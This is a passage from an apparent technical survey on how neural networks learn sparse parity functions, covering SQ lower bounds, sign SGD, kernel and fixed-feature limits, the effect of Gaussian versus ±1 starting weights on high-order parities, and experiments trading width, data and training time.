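This explains both savings over Barak and colleagues' ReLU theorem. The threshold removes the small errors on irrelevant weights, and those errors had raised the required batch size from n^(k−1) to n^k. The ReLU proof also needs about n further steps to train the second layer, whereas Kou and colleagues need only about log n steps in total. But this second saving is smaller than it appears in the table. The ReLU theorem uses the same huge batch size at every step, but standard guarantees for training the second layer also hold with small batches. With small batches after the first step, the total number of examples would be closer to n^k than to n^(k+1).

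The proof for sign SGD requires an activation of degree k, so the experimenter must know the order of the parity in advance. Kou and colleagues suggest extending the proof to ReLU by approximating it with polynomials, but they expect the approximation error to be hard to control during training. Sign steps also treat each input separately, so they may work less well if the data come in a different coordinate system, where the rule no longer depends on just k inputs. Adam, a widely used optimizer, behaves similarly to sign SGD when its steps are small enough.

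### Examples and queries

Kou and colleagues describe n^(k−1) examples as matching the SQ lower bound of n^k queries. The two numbers differ by a factor of n because each example is used in n queries at once, one for the gradient of each of a neuron's n first-layer weights. At n = 50 and k = 4, 125,000 examples with 50 gradient entries each give 50⁴, or 6.25 million.

This way of counting treats each example's contribution to a gradient entry as one very noisy query. It agrees with the earlier argument about tolerance, because estimating an average takes about as many examples as the number of parities that average can test. Each contribution therefore tests about one candidate parity.

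A network with r neurons gets r·n gradient entries from each example, so extra width could in principle reduce the number of examples needed. Edelman and colleagues prove that it can when the starting weights are sparse. But the neurons have to differ from each other. Singh and colleagues prove a lower bound on "effective width", which counts neurons with nearly identical outputs only once. Below that bound, the gradients are zero at the available precision for more than one possible target, so training can't distinguish between those targets.

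The limit also depends on the inputs. Kou and colleagues cite a lower bound of only n^(k/2) examples for a related problem with Gaussian inputs, which is 2,500 when n = 50 and k = 4. Random bits may therefore be a particularly hard case.

### The case k = 2

The theory is most complete for k = 2, where the label depends on whether two hidden bits agree. Kou and colleagues' survey of earlier proofs shows a tradeoff between data and width. Proofs for SGD needed about n² examples and a width of at least n². Other proofs needed only about n examples, but they applied to networks that were infinitely wide or had n^n neurons.

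Glasgow removed the tradeoff. A ReLU network whose width grows only like a power of log n learns from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors, with ordinary SGD on both layers at once. The network starts with small weights and an output close to zero, and training then has two phases:

1. While the output is small, the neurons hardly affect each other. In many of them, the weights on the two relevant bits grow exponentially, either with equal signs or with opposite signs, depending on the sign of the second-layer weight.
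2. Once a neuron's relevant weights dominate, its second-layer weight grows too. This increases the gradient on its first-layer weights, which then grow faster still.

Because of this feedback, only a small share of the neurons needs to find the relevant bits. This proof relies on training both layers together, which many proofs avoid because it complicates the analysis.

Glasgow shows that about n examples, where n is the number of input bits, is close to the best possible for algorithms that treat all directions in the input space alike. But the guarantee is weak for inputs of realistic length. According to Kou and colleagues, reaching a loss of ε requires n to be at least e^((1/ε)^C) for some constant C. Even with C = 1, a loss of 0.1 would require more than 22,000 input bits.

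*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extended the analysis to Gaussian inputs, where the label depends on whether the first two numbers have the same sign. Many inputs now lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes, and neurons grow at different rates. Braun and Imaizumi therefore track four blocks of neurons and show that the blocks stay nearly equal in total strength, even though individual neurons do not.

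About n examples are again enough, up to logarithmic factors, but the guaranteed bound on the loss falls only as 1/√(log log n). Ignoring a constant factor, the bound is 0.62 at n = 1 million and 0.43 at n = 10^100. Most of the loss comes from inputs near the boundary. With high probability, the trained network correctly classifies any input beyond a fixed distance from the boundary.

Attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to weight its input positions, can also find the two bits. *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studies a model with one attention layer and two heads. Each head computes a weighted average of the input bits, and the model multiplies the two averages. This resembles a PolyNet with k = 2, except that the weights in each average are positive and sum to 1.

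An attention head scores each position and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a position whose score is far enough above the rest gets almost all the weight. The first population gradient raises the scores of the two relevant positions above the rest, and a single very large step then concentrates nearly all the attention on them. The two heads start with opposite biases, so they attend to different bits.

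The number of trained parameters in the heads grows only as a power of log n, whereas an ordinary first layer needs at least one weight per input. This saving does not extend to data, since the proof for finite samples requires more than n⁴ examples, far more than Glasgow's result. That bound is probably loose, because at n = 512 it would be about 70 billion examples, and Han and Ghoshdastidar trained models with inputs up to that length on 40,000. The first version of their paper gave a theorem for every k, using k heads. The revised version covers only k = 2, because the starting weights that separate two heads do not extend easily to more.

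### Why fixed features are not enough

In all of these methods, training changes which combinations of inputs the network computes. A simpler approach is to choose a set of functions of the input, called features, in advance and learn only the weight of each one.

A very wide network can act as a linear model with fixed features. With standard starting weights, each weight barely moves during training, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The model has one feature per weight, which is how strongly the output responds to that weight at the start of training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes this behavior, and the linear approximation becomes exact at infinite width.

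Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that fixed features are inefficient for parities. It again uses the fact that the squared correlations between a function and all the parities add up to at most the function's average square. Suppose there are D features. One can replace them with at most D uncorrelated functions, each with an average square of 1, that can form the same combinations. The share of a parity that the best combination captures is the sum of its squared correlations with these functions. Each function contributes at most 1 in total across all the parities, so

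average share captured ≤ D / (n choose k)

Reaching an average squared error of ε, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, requires at least (1 − ε)·(n choose k) features. With n = 50, k = 4 and 10,000 features, the best combination therefore captures at most 4.3% of a parity on average, even with unlimited data.

Kernel methods, including the NTK, can use infinitely many features, but the same argument gives a lower bound on the number of examples they need. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each of the m training inputs. These similarities act as m features that do not depend on the labels, so m must be at least (1 − ε)·(n choose k). Hsu notes that this holds even if the learner chooses its own training inputs before seeing any labels. That freedom lets other algorithms learn from a number of examples that grows only with k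 and log n.

A learner could instead compute all 230,300 parities as features and use a few dozen examples to pick the one that fits, but this amounts to exhaustive search. A method with fixed features therefore needs about n^k features or, if it is a kernel method, about n^k examples.

Hsu's bound concerns squared error, but a classifier only has to get the sign right. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) proves more general limits that cover other losses. Barak and colleagues use such results to derive a lower bound, for the hinge loss, on the number of features multiplied by the squared length of the weight vector, so fewer features can suffice only if the weights are larger.

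For trained networks of practical width, the proven advantage over fixed features is much greater in network size than in the number of examples. Barak and colleagues' ReLU theorem and Kou and colleagues' theorem both need a width that hardly depends on n, while fixed-feature methods need about n^k features. The gap between n^k and n^(k−1) examples is only one factor of n, and constants can offset most of it. At n = 50 and k = 4, Hsu's bound approaches 230,300 examples for small errors, less than twice the 125,000 from Kou and colleagues' rate.

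The measured gap is far wider. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compared NTK regression with a two-layer ReLU network of 512 neurons, trained with Adam. For n = 30 and k = 4, with 10,000 examples, the NTK had a test error of 1.01, no better than always predicting zero, while the network's error was about 0.0000003. For k = 3, there are only 4,060 candidate sets, so Hsu's bound no longer rules out success with 5,000 examples, but the NTK still had an error of 0.76.

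On smooth functions, Ganguli and Constantinescu found that the NTK matched or beat the network once there was enough data, so kernels are not worse in general. On parity with n = 30 and k = 4, the network learned from 10,000 examples, fewer than n^(k−1) = 27,000. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds for online training, because the network went over the same examples many times.

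## Parities of high order and the choice of starting weights

The proofs so far assume that k stays small while n grows. For a fixed n, the number of candidate sets rises and then falls as k increases, because choosing the k bits that matter is equivalent to choosing the n − k bits that don't. At n = 50 there are 19,600 sets of order 3, about 1.3 × 10^14 of order 25, 19,600 of order 47, and one of order 50. A learner given that k = n needs no queries in the SQ model, because it can output the product of all the bits.

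Ordinary networks still fail on this parity. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) cites three earlier studies in which fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights (independent draws from a bell curve) did not learn it. The explanation depends on the starting weights. The query bound can't explain these failures because it concerns only the worst parity for each algorithm.

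### What symmetry can prove

Abbe and Boix-Adserà use the earlier symmetry argument, that random starting weights treat all input positions alike, to derive a lower bound on the number of steps noisy gradient descent needs. This algorithm follows the population gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every step. If the noise is about as large as the steps, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as the number of candidate sets. At n = 50, that is roughly 19,600 steps for orders 3 and 47, and 10^14 for order 25.

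They also show that if the starting weights are independent and symmetric, meaning that w and −w are equally likely, then some fully connected network can get a usable advantage over guessing in polynomially many steps if and only if k or n − k stays bounded as n grows.

Symmetric starting weights also treat a bit and its negation alike, which makes some fixed functions hard to learn, such as the sum of all n bits modulo 8. Reordering the bits doesn't change this sum, but flipping the signs of an unknown subset of them produces a huge family of different functions, and a network that can learn one of these can learn them all. Abbe and Boix-Adserà use this to prove that plain SGD can't learn the sum from noisy labels in polynomial time, assuming noisy parities are hard to learn for every efficient algorithm.

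Neither argument applies to the parity of all bits, because reordering the bits leaves it unchanged and flipping their signs can at most negate it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà left open whether Gaussian starting weights make this parity provably hard to learn, and two groups have since shown that they do for some forms of training.

### Why Gaussian starting weights give almost no signal

Shoshani and Shamir look at the correlation between a parity of order k and a neuron's on/off state, [sum > 0]. This is the kind of Fourier coefficient that determines the gradient. For Gaussian weights and no bias, they prove that

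average of (coefficient)² < 6·e^(−k/4)

The proof replaces the square with an average over two independent random inputs, x and x′:

average of (coefficient)² = average of y · y′ · P(x, x′)

Here y and y′ are the two labels, and P(x, x′) is the probability that a neuron with random weights is on for both inputs. Gaussian weights favor no direction, so this probability depends only on the angle between the inputs. Let u be the average of x_i·x′_i over all n positions, which is 1 if the inputs are identical and 0 if they agree on exactly half their bits. Then

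P(x, x′) = ¼ + arcsin(u)/(2π)

The arcsine is a sum of powers of u, and the power u^j contains products of at most j different terms x_i·x′_i. Since y·y′ is a product of k such terms, one for each relevant bit, orthogonality makes every power below k average to zero when multiplied by y·y′. The remaining powers, from k upward, make a total contribution that is exponentially small in k.

The bound is trivial for k below 13, because a squared coefficient can't exceed ¼ and 6·e^(−k/4) is larger than that. At high orders, the bound shows that the coefficients differ greatly from those of neurons with weights of +1 and −1, which are the same size as the majority vote's. The table compares the two for the parity of all bits. Its last two columns use the rule that detecting a correlation c takes about 1/c² examples.

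| n = k | Coefficient, weights of ±1 | Typical coefficient, Gaussian weights | Examples to detect, ±1 | Examples to detect, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.056 | below 0.0042 | about 320 | above 57,000 |
| 101 | 0.040 | below 0.000008 | about 630 | above 10^10 |
| 201 | 0.028 | below 3 × 10^−11 | about 1,300 | above 10^21 |

### From small gradients to failed training

Small gradients at the start don't by themselves prove that training fails, because the weights could drift to a place where the gradient is larger. Such places exist. If the weights are 1 on the relevant bits and 0 elsewhere, the coefficient can shrink only polynomially with k. Shoshani and Shamir have to show that training is unlikely to reach one of them, which they do in three steps:

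1. They compare the real run with an altered one, in which any gradient shorter than e^(−k/18) counts as zero. The noise added at each step almost completely hides the difference between the two.
2. The altered run is a pure random walk until it reaches a point with a larger gradient. A Gaussian random walk from a Gaussian start favors no direction at any step, so the bound on the coefficients keeps applying, and the walk probably never reaches such a point.
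3. A network whose weights come from a pure random walk almost certainly has a correlation with the parity that is close to zero.

The resulting theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of r neurons, trained on the correlation loss. This loss is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that outputs the parity exactly. Both the starting weights and the noise at each of the T steps are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For n ≥ 30, the theorem requires

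k ≥ 72·ln(6·r·n·σ) and k ≥ 72·ln(5·r·n·σ²·(T + 1))

The loss after T steps is then within e^(−k/18) of zero, with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−k/18)

where η is the learning rate. For any fixed parity whose order grows faster than log n, the required number of steps therefore grows faster than any power of n. It makes no difference whether the experimenter knows which bits are relevant, as long as the starting weights don't reflect that knowledge.

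However, the theorem's constants are large. For a network with 1,000 neurons, 2,000 inputs, σ = 1 and 10,000 training steps, the second condition requires k to be at least 72·ln(10^11), or about 1,824. With fewer than about 1,800 inputs, the theorem covers no parity for this width, noise level and training time. Reducing σ to 0.01 lowers the threshold at 2,000 inputs only to about 1,160. So the theorem explains why learning gets harder as the order rises, but not why networks fail even with a few dozen bits.

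In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for all orders of at least n/2. They define gradient alignment as the average squared difference between the gradient on the real labels and the gradient on random labels. If gradient alignment is exponentially small at the start and stays small when Gaussian noise moves the weights, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss does hardly better than guessing. This part of the argument holds for any yes/no target and any network with a linear output layer, so it could apply to tasks other than parity.

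Abbe and colleagues also computed the alignment for a single ReLU neuron with up to 40 inputs, using the hinge loss, which neither proof covers. The alignment appeared to fall faster than any power of n for Gaussian weights, but only polynomially for weights of ±1. For moderate n, these calculations are better evidence than the theorems.

Extending the proofs to other losses is difficult because the neurons then affect each other's gradients, and the weights may come to favor some directions. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove hardness only for a single ReLU neuron, where the possible gain is already tiny. For k = 50, their best example of a neuron reduces the loss from 1 to 0.99995, and training does not achieve even that reduction. The question is also open for plain SGD, because its sampling noise depends on the current weights and does not favor all directions equally. Shoshani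 and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad class of networks, but some restriction is necessary because contrived networks can learn them.

Training might also remain difficult after a network has made some progress. One of the flat saddle points that Furman and colleagues found in tree tensor networks corresponds to a model that has learned the parity of all bits "halfway". At n = 50, moving a distance of 0.1 from that point would lower the loss by only about 10^−25, up to a constant factor.

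### Why weights of +1 and −1 work

If every weight is +1 or −1, the neuron's weighted sum already determines the parity of all the bits. The label follows the same zigzag as before, reversing each time the sum changes by 2. In a formula, with s for the weighted sum,

product of all x_i = (product of all w_i) · (−1)^((n − s)/2)

With Gaussian weights, each bit changes the sum by a different amount, and inputs with opposite labels can have almost the same sum.

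Abbe and Boix-Adserà used this with a bump-shaped activation, which outputs 1 if the sum is between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 otherwise. For even n and weights of ±1, the neuron outputs 1 only when the sum is 0, and all those inputs have the same label. At n = 50 the sum is 0 on 11% of inputs, so the neuron has a correlation of 0.11 with the parity or its negative. Their theorem guarantees only a small advantage over guessing, and it requires this unusual activation.

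Abbe and colleagues obtained perfect accuracy with ReLU neurons. In their simplest proof, the first-layer weights stay fixed at their starting values of ±1, the second-layer weights start at zero, and one step of gradient descent on the correlation loss is enough:

1. The gradient on each second-layer weight is, up to sign, the correlation between that neuron's output and the label. For the parity of all bits, this correlation has the same size in every neuron, about 0.057 at n = 50, and it shrinks only like 1/√n. Its sign depends on the product of the neuron's starting weights.
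2. The step therefore gives every neuron a second-layer weight of equal size, with the sign that makes it agree with the label on average.
3. For any given input, the neurons' outputs now add up to the correct label plus random variation. With enough neurons, the variation is too small to change the sign on any of the 2^n inputs.

The proof requires on the order of n⁴ ReLU neurons, or n² if the activation is capped at 5. At n = 50, ignoring constants, that is 6.25 million or 2,500 neurons. In experiments that trained only the second layer, about n² neurons were enough with a capped activation but not with an ordinary ReLU. Abbe and colleagues suspect that n³ or n^3.5 would be enough for the ordinary ReLU. A separate theorem covers training both layers with SGD on the hinge loss, and guarantees that at most about n³ examples ever change the weights.

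The method also works when a few bits are irrelevant, but learning gets harder as their number grows. Each irrelevant bit shifts the sum without changing the label, which blurs the alternating pattern. For a parity of order n − a, with a fixed, the ReLU proof requires on the order of n^(4 + 2⌈a/2⌉) neurons, where ⌈a/2⌉ is a/2 rounded up. One or two irrelevant bits raise the requirement from n⁴ to n⁶, and three or four raise it to n⁸. If both a and k grow with n, Abbe and Boix-Adserà's symmetry bound rules out success.

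This contrast weakens another attempt to prove that the parity of all bits is hard to learn. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) considers a model that has to learn the distribution of n-bit strings with an even number of −1s. The paper adds n random bits and swaps some of them with the original ones, which gives 2^n possible places for the relevant bits and makes learning hard in the SQ model. It concludes that the original task was hard too, since adding random bits should not make an easy task difficult. But adding them does make the task difficult for classifiers with starting weights of ±1, which can learn the parity of all n bits but not the same parity hidden among 2n bits.

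### How much perturbation destroys the effect

Abbe and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to starting weights of ±1 to find out how special those weights are. They prove that training on the parity of all bits still succeeds if s is at most a small constant divided by n, and that noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss fails if s is above some larger constant. The constant in the first result is at most 1/72, so at n = 50 the proof covers s only up to about 0.0003.

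In practice, networks tolerate much more noise. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU neurons, using SGD on the hinge loss with batches of 64. With 50 inputs, accuracy fell as the noise increased, but the networks still learned something at noise levels of s = 0.1 and 0.2. With 100 to 200 inputs, they did not learn at these levels.

A rough calculation suggests that this happens because the noise changes the weighted sum by about s·√n, while sums with opposite labels are only 2 apart. At s = 0.1, the typical change is 0.7 for n = 50 and 1.4 for n = 200. The tolerable noise should therefore shrink roughly like 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n in the proof. Abbe and colleagues leave the exact threshold open.

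Discrete starting weights are not enough either. The same networks failed when their starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Flipping a bit then changes a neuron's weighted sum by 2 or 4, so the sum no longer determines the label. The networks also failed when a half, a third or a fifth of the weights started at zero. Even with a fifth at zero, the chance that a given first-layer neuron has nonzero weights on all 50 bits is about 1 in 70,000, and a neuron with a zero weight on any of them has no correlation with their parity.

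For low orders, the choice between these distributions hardly matters. Abbe and colleagues saw no significant difference between starting weights of ±1, perturbed weights and Gaussian weights when they trained on parities of order 3 and 5 with 50 inputs. Their explanation is that most of the effort goes into finding the relevant bits with any of these distributions.

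## Trading width, data, training time and luck

More data, a larger network, a longer training run or lucky starting weights can each help gradient descent find the relevant bits. Edelman and colleagues proved a lower bound that covers all four resources, then trained about 200,000 networks to see how far one can replace another in practice.

### One bound for four resources

The bound applies to gradient descent on a loss such as the squared error, when each gradient entry is accurate only to within τ. Let δ be the probability that training succeeds. For at least one parity of order k, and apart from a constant factor, success requires

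number of weights × T / τ² ≥ δ × (n choose k)

A two-layer network of width r has about r·n weights. The term 1/τ² stands for the number of examples needed for that accuracy.

The resources multiply because every gradient entry at every step is another opportunity for the target to show up. As in the SQ bound, the squared correlations between one entry and all the parities add up to at most 1, so their average over the candidate sets is at most 1/(n choose k). A run computes one entry per weight per step. For a randomly chosen target, the probability that any entry's correlation with it exceeds τ in absolute value is therefore at most the number of entries divided by τ²·(n choose k). If no entry's correlation exceeds τ, errors of size τ can hide the target completely.

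Exhaustive search is the simplest example of these tradeoffs. With n = 50 and k = 4, there are 230,300 candidate sets, and a few dozen examples are enough to test each one. A learner that tests one set per step needs up to 230,300 steps, and one that tests 1,000 at a time needs up to 231. A learner that tests only 2,303 randomly chosen sets has a 1% chance of success. Relying on luck doesn't reduce the average amount of work, since a hundred such attempts test as many sets as the full search and have only a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

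More data can replace tests because a precise average responds to many candidates at once. The bound also allows mixtures, such as n^(k/2) weights with n^(k/2) examples, or 2,500 of each in this case. Networks with fixed features can't make this trade, because they need about n^k examples however wide they are.

### Sparse starting weights as parallel search

Edelman and colleagues prove that a network can make one of these exchanges, which a lower bound doesn't show. It can exchange width for data if its starting weights are sparse. Each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs, called its active inputs, and 0 on the rest. All the weights can change during training.

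At the start, such a neuron takes a majority vote of s inputs instead of n. If all k relevant bits are among them, the gradient signal is as strong as in a problem with only s inputs, and detecting it takes on the order of s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). With n = 50, k = 4 and s = 10, about one neuron in 1,100 includes all four relevant bits, and it needs on the order of 10³ examples instead of 50³.

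| Active inputs s (n = 50, k = 4) | Neurons that cover all four relevant bits | Order of examples needed, s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | all | 125,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 18 | 15,600 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 46,000 | 125 |

Width is an inefficient substitute for data here. Going from 25 active inputs to 10 divides the number of examples needed by about 16, but it takes 60 times as many neurons to get one that covers the relevant bits. The number of examples can also fall by less than s³ scaling would give. With 11 of 51 inputs active, the formula for majority's coefficients gives a Fourier gap 7.3 times as large as with all 51 active. This reduces the number of examples by a factor of about 53, compared with the factor of 100 from s³ scaling.

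The other neurons contribute little. If a neuron's active inputs leave out two or more relevant bits, its population gradient is exactly zero, because its on/off state doesn't depend on those bits and so can't cancel them. If they leave out only one relevant bit, the neuron gets a signal only on that bit. In the proof, the first step erases the starting weights, and negative biases then keep all these neurons switched off.

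Some neurons learn from unusually few examples, and Edelman and colleagues call them "winning lottery tickets". Frankle and Carbin introduced the term in 2018 for small parts of a network whose starting weights happen to make them easy to train. A wider network has more neurons, so it is more likely to contain a winning ticket, and gradient descent trains all the neurons in parallel.

The full theorem holds for even k and reaches a loss of at most ε with 99% probability. Apart from constants that depend on k, it requires:

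- a width of (n/s)^k
- (s/k)^(k−1)·n²·log n examples
- 1/ε² steps

If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width doesn't depend on n, but the number of examples grows like n^(k+1), as in the earlier theorem for ReLU networks. If s stays fixed as n grows, n²·log n examples are enough, but the width grows like n^k. Setting small gradient entries to zero, as Kou and colleagues do, would remove the factor n², so the number of examples would grow only logarithmically with n.

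The theorem doesn't apply to the small example in the table. Its proof requires the number of active inputs, s, to be odd, larger than 4k and at least on the order of 1/ε². For a loss of ε = 0.1, s must be at least a constant times 100.

### Fewer active inputs than relevant bits

If s is smaller than k, no neuron can start with all the relevant bits as active inputs, but some start with a few of them. With n = 51, k = 4 and s = 2, about one neuron in 210 starts with two relevant bits as its active inputs, which leaves only two to find in training.

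For this case, Edelman and colleagues give the other inputs tiny equal weights instead of zero. On the half of all examples where the two active inputs cancel, the tiny weights determine whether the neuron switches on. The signal on a missing relevant bit now depends on a majority coefficient of order 1 instead of order 3. With these numbers, the Fourier gap is about 26 times as large as for a neuron with all 51 inputs active, so the neuron needs about 1/680 as many examples.

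This is a better trade than with 11 active inputs, where about one neuron in 760 covers all the relevant bits and saves only a factor of 53.

The theorem for s < k active inputs assumes that k and s are both even. It requires a width on the order of (n/k)^s and about (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. Compared with giving every input a nonzero starting weight, this reduces the data by a factor of about n^s and increases the width by the same factor.

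This result is only partly proved. The proof shows that after one gradient step, with small entries set to zero, the network contains a subnetwork that approximates the parity. It doesn't show that further training will make the whole network rely on that subnetwork. For that to happen, weight decay would have to remove the large weights on irrelevant inputs without destroying the good subnetwork, which Edelman and colleagues conjecture it does.

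Neither theorem covers s close to k. If k is known, a network with somewhat more than n^k neurons and exactly k active inputs per neuron will very probably contain a neuron with the right inputs from the start. Training would then only have to select that neuron, but there is no proof yet that training can do so from few examples.

### What the training runs found

In the main experiments, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with ordinary SGD on parities of order 3 and 4. The inputs had 50 to 300 bits, the networks were 10 to 100,000 neurons wide, and the datasets had 100 to a million examples. They ran each setting 50 times, for up to 100,000 steps with batches of 32. A run succeeded if its error on 10,000 held-out examples fell to 10% or less.

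Edelman, Goel and colleagues, in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, the conference version of the same paper, give the success rate for every setting. These are some of the rates for n = 100 and k = 3, with ordinary starting weights on all inputs:

| Width r | m = 2,000 | m = 3,000 | m = 6,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 6% | 26% | 56% |
| 100 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 100% |
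| 1,000 | 2% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows a success frontier, where wider networks can learn from datasets that are too small for narrow ones, but even a large increase in width saves little data. With 100 neurons, 98% of runs succeeded on 6,000 examples. Reaching a similar rate with 3,000 examples took 100,000 neurons, so a thousandfold increase in width only halved the data needed. With 1,000 examples, no network succeeded at any width, even though about 18 examples contain enough information to identify the set.

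Training repeatedly on the same examples reduced the amount of data needed much more than widening the network did. A full run on 3,000 examples uses each one about 1,070 times. At k = 4, networks with 100,000 neurons learned from 3,000 examples in all 50 runs, although n^(k−1) is a million.

The four-resource bound can't explain where the frontier lies. With small batches, 1/τ² corresponds to the batch size rather than the dataset size, so the left side of the bound roughly measures total computation. For k = 4, 10-neuron networks with 300 inputs exceed the bound by a factor of about 30 in 100,000 steps, but none of them learned, even with fresh data. Edelman and colleagues note that their experiments are too coarse to show exactly how the smallest workable dataset depends on n, k and width.

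Apart from small fluctuations, making a network wider never reduced its success rate. Wider networks also needed fewer steps. Standard capacity-based theory predicts the opposite, since a larger network can memorize more of its training set. But larger datasets sometimes made learning less reliable.

### Two active inputs per neuron

Edelman and colleagues repeated the experiments with sparse starting weights. In smaller preliminary tests on wide networks, two active inputs per neuron had worked best, though they don't fully understand why.

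At k = 3, part of the reason is easy to calculate. Suppose both of a neuron's active inputs are relevant, its other weights are zero and it has a small nonzero bias. The gradient on the third relevant bit then has size ¼ for any n, and the gradient on every irrelevant bit is exactly zero. At n = 100, about one neuron in 1,650 starts this way. But at k = 4, the population gradient of every such neuron starts at zero, so random fluctuations must first move the other weights away from zero.

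Even at k = 4, switching from ordinary to sparse starting weights raised the success rate from 0% to 98% with n = 100, 2,000 examples and 10,000 neurons.

But the exact size of the advantage is uncertain, because some of the results look too regular. With 150 inputs, k = 4 and fresh data, all 50 sparse networks with 30 neurons succeeded. If each network had drawn its own random pairs, fewer than 2% of them would have contained a neuron with two relevant active inputs. With 200 inputs, the same success rate took 3,000 neurons. This may be because the runs at each input length shared the same random pairs. Each success rate would then depend on the luck of a single draw rather than an average over many.

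In a separate experiment, Edelman and colleagues tested more directly whether a few lucky neurons are responsible for the learning. They trained a network with 100 neurons on a parity with n = 50 and k = 5, again with two active inputs per neuron. They kept only the five neurons with the largest weights after training, reset them to their starting weights and trained them alone. The error fell quickly, even with different random batches. Most five-neuron networks with new random starting weights did not learn in the same time. This is good evidence that the original five neurons learned quickly because of their starting weights, though it comes from pruning a single trained network.

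### A test on real tabular data

Sparse parity resembles tabular data, such as credit records, in some ways. Each column has its own meaning, many columns may be irrelevant, and the answer can change abruptly when a few of them change. Neural networks often do worse on such data than methods based on decision trees.

Edelman and colleagues therefore tried wide networks and sparse starting weights on 16 classification tasks that Grinsztajn and colleagues assembled in 2022. The datasets had between 3,434 and 940,160 examples and between 8 and 420 columns. To see the effect of scarce data, they also trained on small random samples of each dataset, with 100 runs per setting. They compared the networks with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

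Wider networks nearly always did better, and sparse starting weights sometimes helped, especially on small samples. Two active inputs were almost always better than four, as on parity. The parity experiments used only networks with one hidden layer, but on the tabular tasks such networks almost always did worse than deeper ones of the same width.

The comparison with random forests is less favorable. For each task, the table compares the network and the forest with the lowest median test error:

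| Training data used | Network better | Random forest better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 tasks | 8 tasks | 1 task |
| 10% | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 1 task |
| 1% | 2 tasks | 14 tasks | none |

Many of the differences are smaller than one percentage point, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the trend is clear enough to show that random forests still have the advantage when data is scarcest, even though width and sparse starting weights help networks learn from little data. Edelman and colleagues call the benchmark results preliminary and note that fair comparisons between networks and tree-based methods are hard to design. They tested pruning only on parity, so it is unclear whether lucky neurons explain the gains on real data.

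### Why three million neurons brought no proportional speedup

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that width saves time and data. Barak and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 3 million neurons on parities of order 3 with 30, 40 and 50 inputs. They ran each setting 1,000 times, using fresh batches of 128 examples.

Learning time leveled off at large widths, and the main benefit of extra width was that very slow runs became rarer. If the neurons had acted as independent random guesses, a network with r neurons would have learned about r times as fast as one with a single neuron. At n = 50, 3 million neurons would then have tested each of the 19,600 candidate sets about 150 times per step.

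The results differ mainly because the supply of data differs. With fresh examples at every step, even a typical neuron eventually gets enough data to distinguish the relevant bits. Its weights still have to grow step by step, and adding more neurons doesn't remove that wait. With a fixed dataset of 3,000 examples, the signal in a typical neuron may be too weak to stand out from chance correlations, but a neuron with an unusually large Fourier gap can still distinguish the relevant bits. A wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron.

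The two studies also measure different things. Barak and colleagues looked for a proportional fall in learning time, while Edelman and colleagues counted the runs that succeeded before a deadline. When very slow runs become rarer, more runs meet the deadline, even if the typical learning time barely changes. In the later experiments with fresh data, where n = 200 and k = 3, the success rate rose from 12% with 100 neurons to 68% with 1,000 and 100% with 10,000.

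Both results are consistent with the four-resource bound, which gives the minimum combination of resources and doesn't guarantee that adding more of any one will help. Ordinary starting weights are spread over all the inputs, so the neurons' Fourier gaps probably differ much less than they do with sparse starting weights. The best of 100,000 neurons may then be only slightly better than the best of 100, which would explain why extra width saved so little data.

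### Counting only neurons that differ

Singh and colleagues describe the tradeoff between width and data using effective width instead of the number of neurons. Effective width is the smallest number R for which combinations of R functions can approximate every neuron's output to a chosen accuracy, so a thousand identical neurons have an effective width of 1. They measure the error by the total weight needed to build the difference between a neuron's output and its approximation out of neurons.

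Their lower bound uses the same counting argument as the SQ bound. Each neuron has one gradient entry per input, so an effective width of R provides only about R·n distinct queries. Each query can respond to at most about 1/τ² parities, and there are about n^k candidates for fixed k. The network therefore needs

R ≥ n^(k−1) · τ²

apart from constants. The bound covers learners that leave the first layer unchanged when all its gradients are zero.

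Singh and colleagues also construct a network of tanh neurons, each with s active inputs, that comes close to this limit. They use the neurons that Edelman and colleagues switch off in their proof, those that leave out exactly one relevant bit. Each of these neurons reveals the bit it leaves out, so different neurons can identify different parts of S. With n = 50, k = 4 and s = 10, about one random neuron in 160 contains a given set of three relevant bits, whereas only one in 1,100 contains all four. A carefully chosen collection of about (n/s)^(k−1)·log n neurons can identify any parity of order k from a single round of gradients.

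If N fresh examples give a precision of τ² = 1/N, the two results together imply that

R × N ≈ n^(k−1)

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. At n = 50 and k = 4 the right side is 125,000, so an effective width of 125 would go with 1,000 examples, and an effective width of 1,000 with 125. For a single step, the four-resource bound has the same form, since a width of r means about r·n weights. Effective width adds the condition that the neurons must differ from each other.

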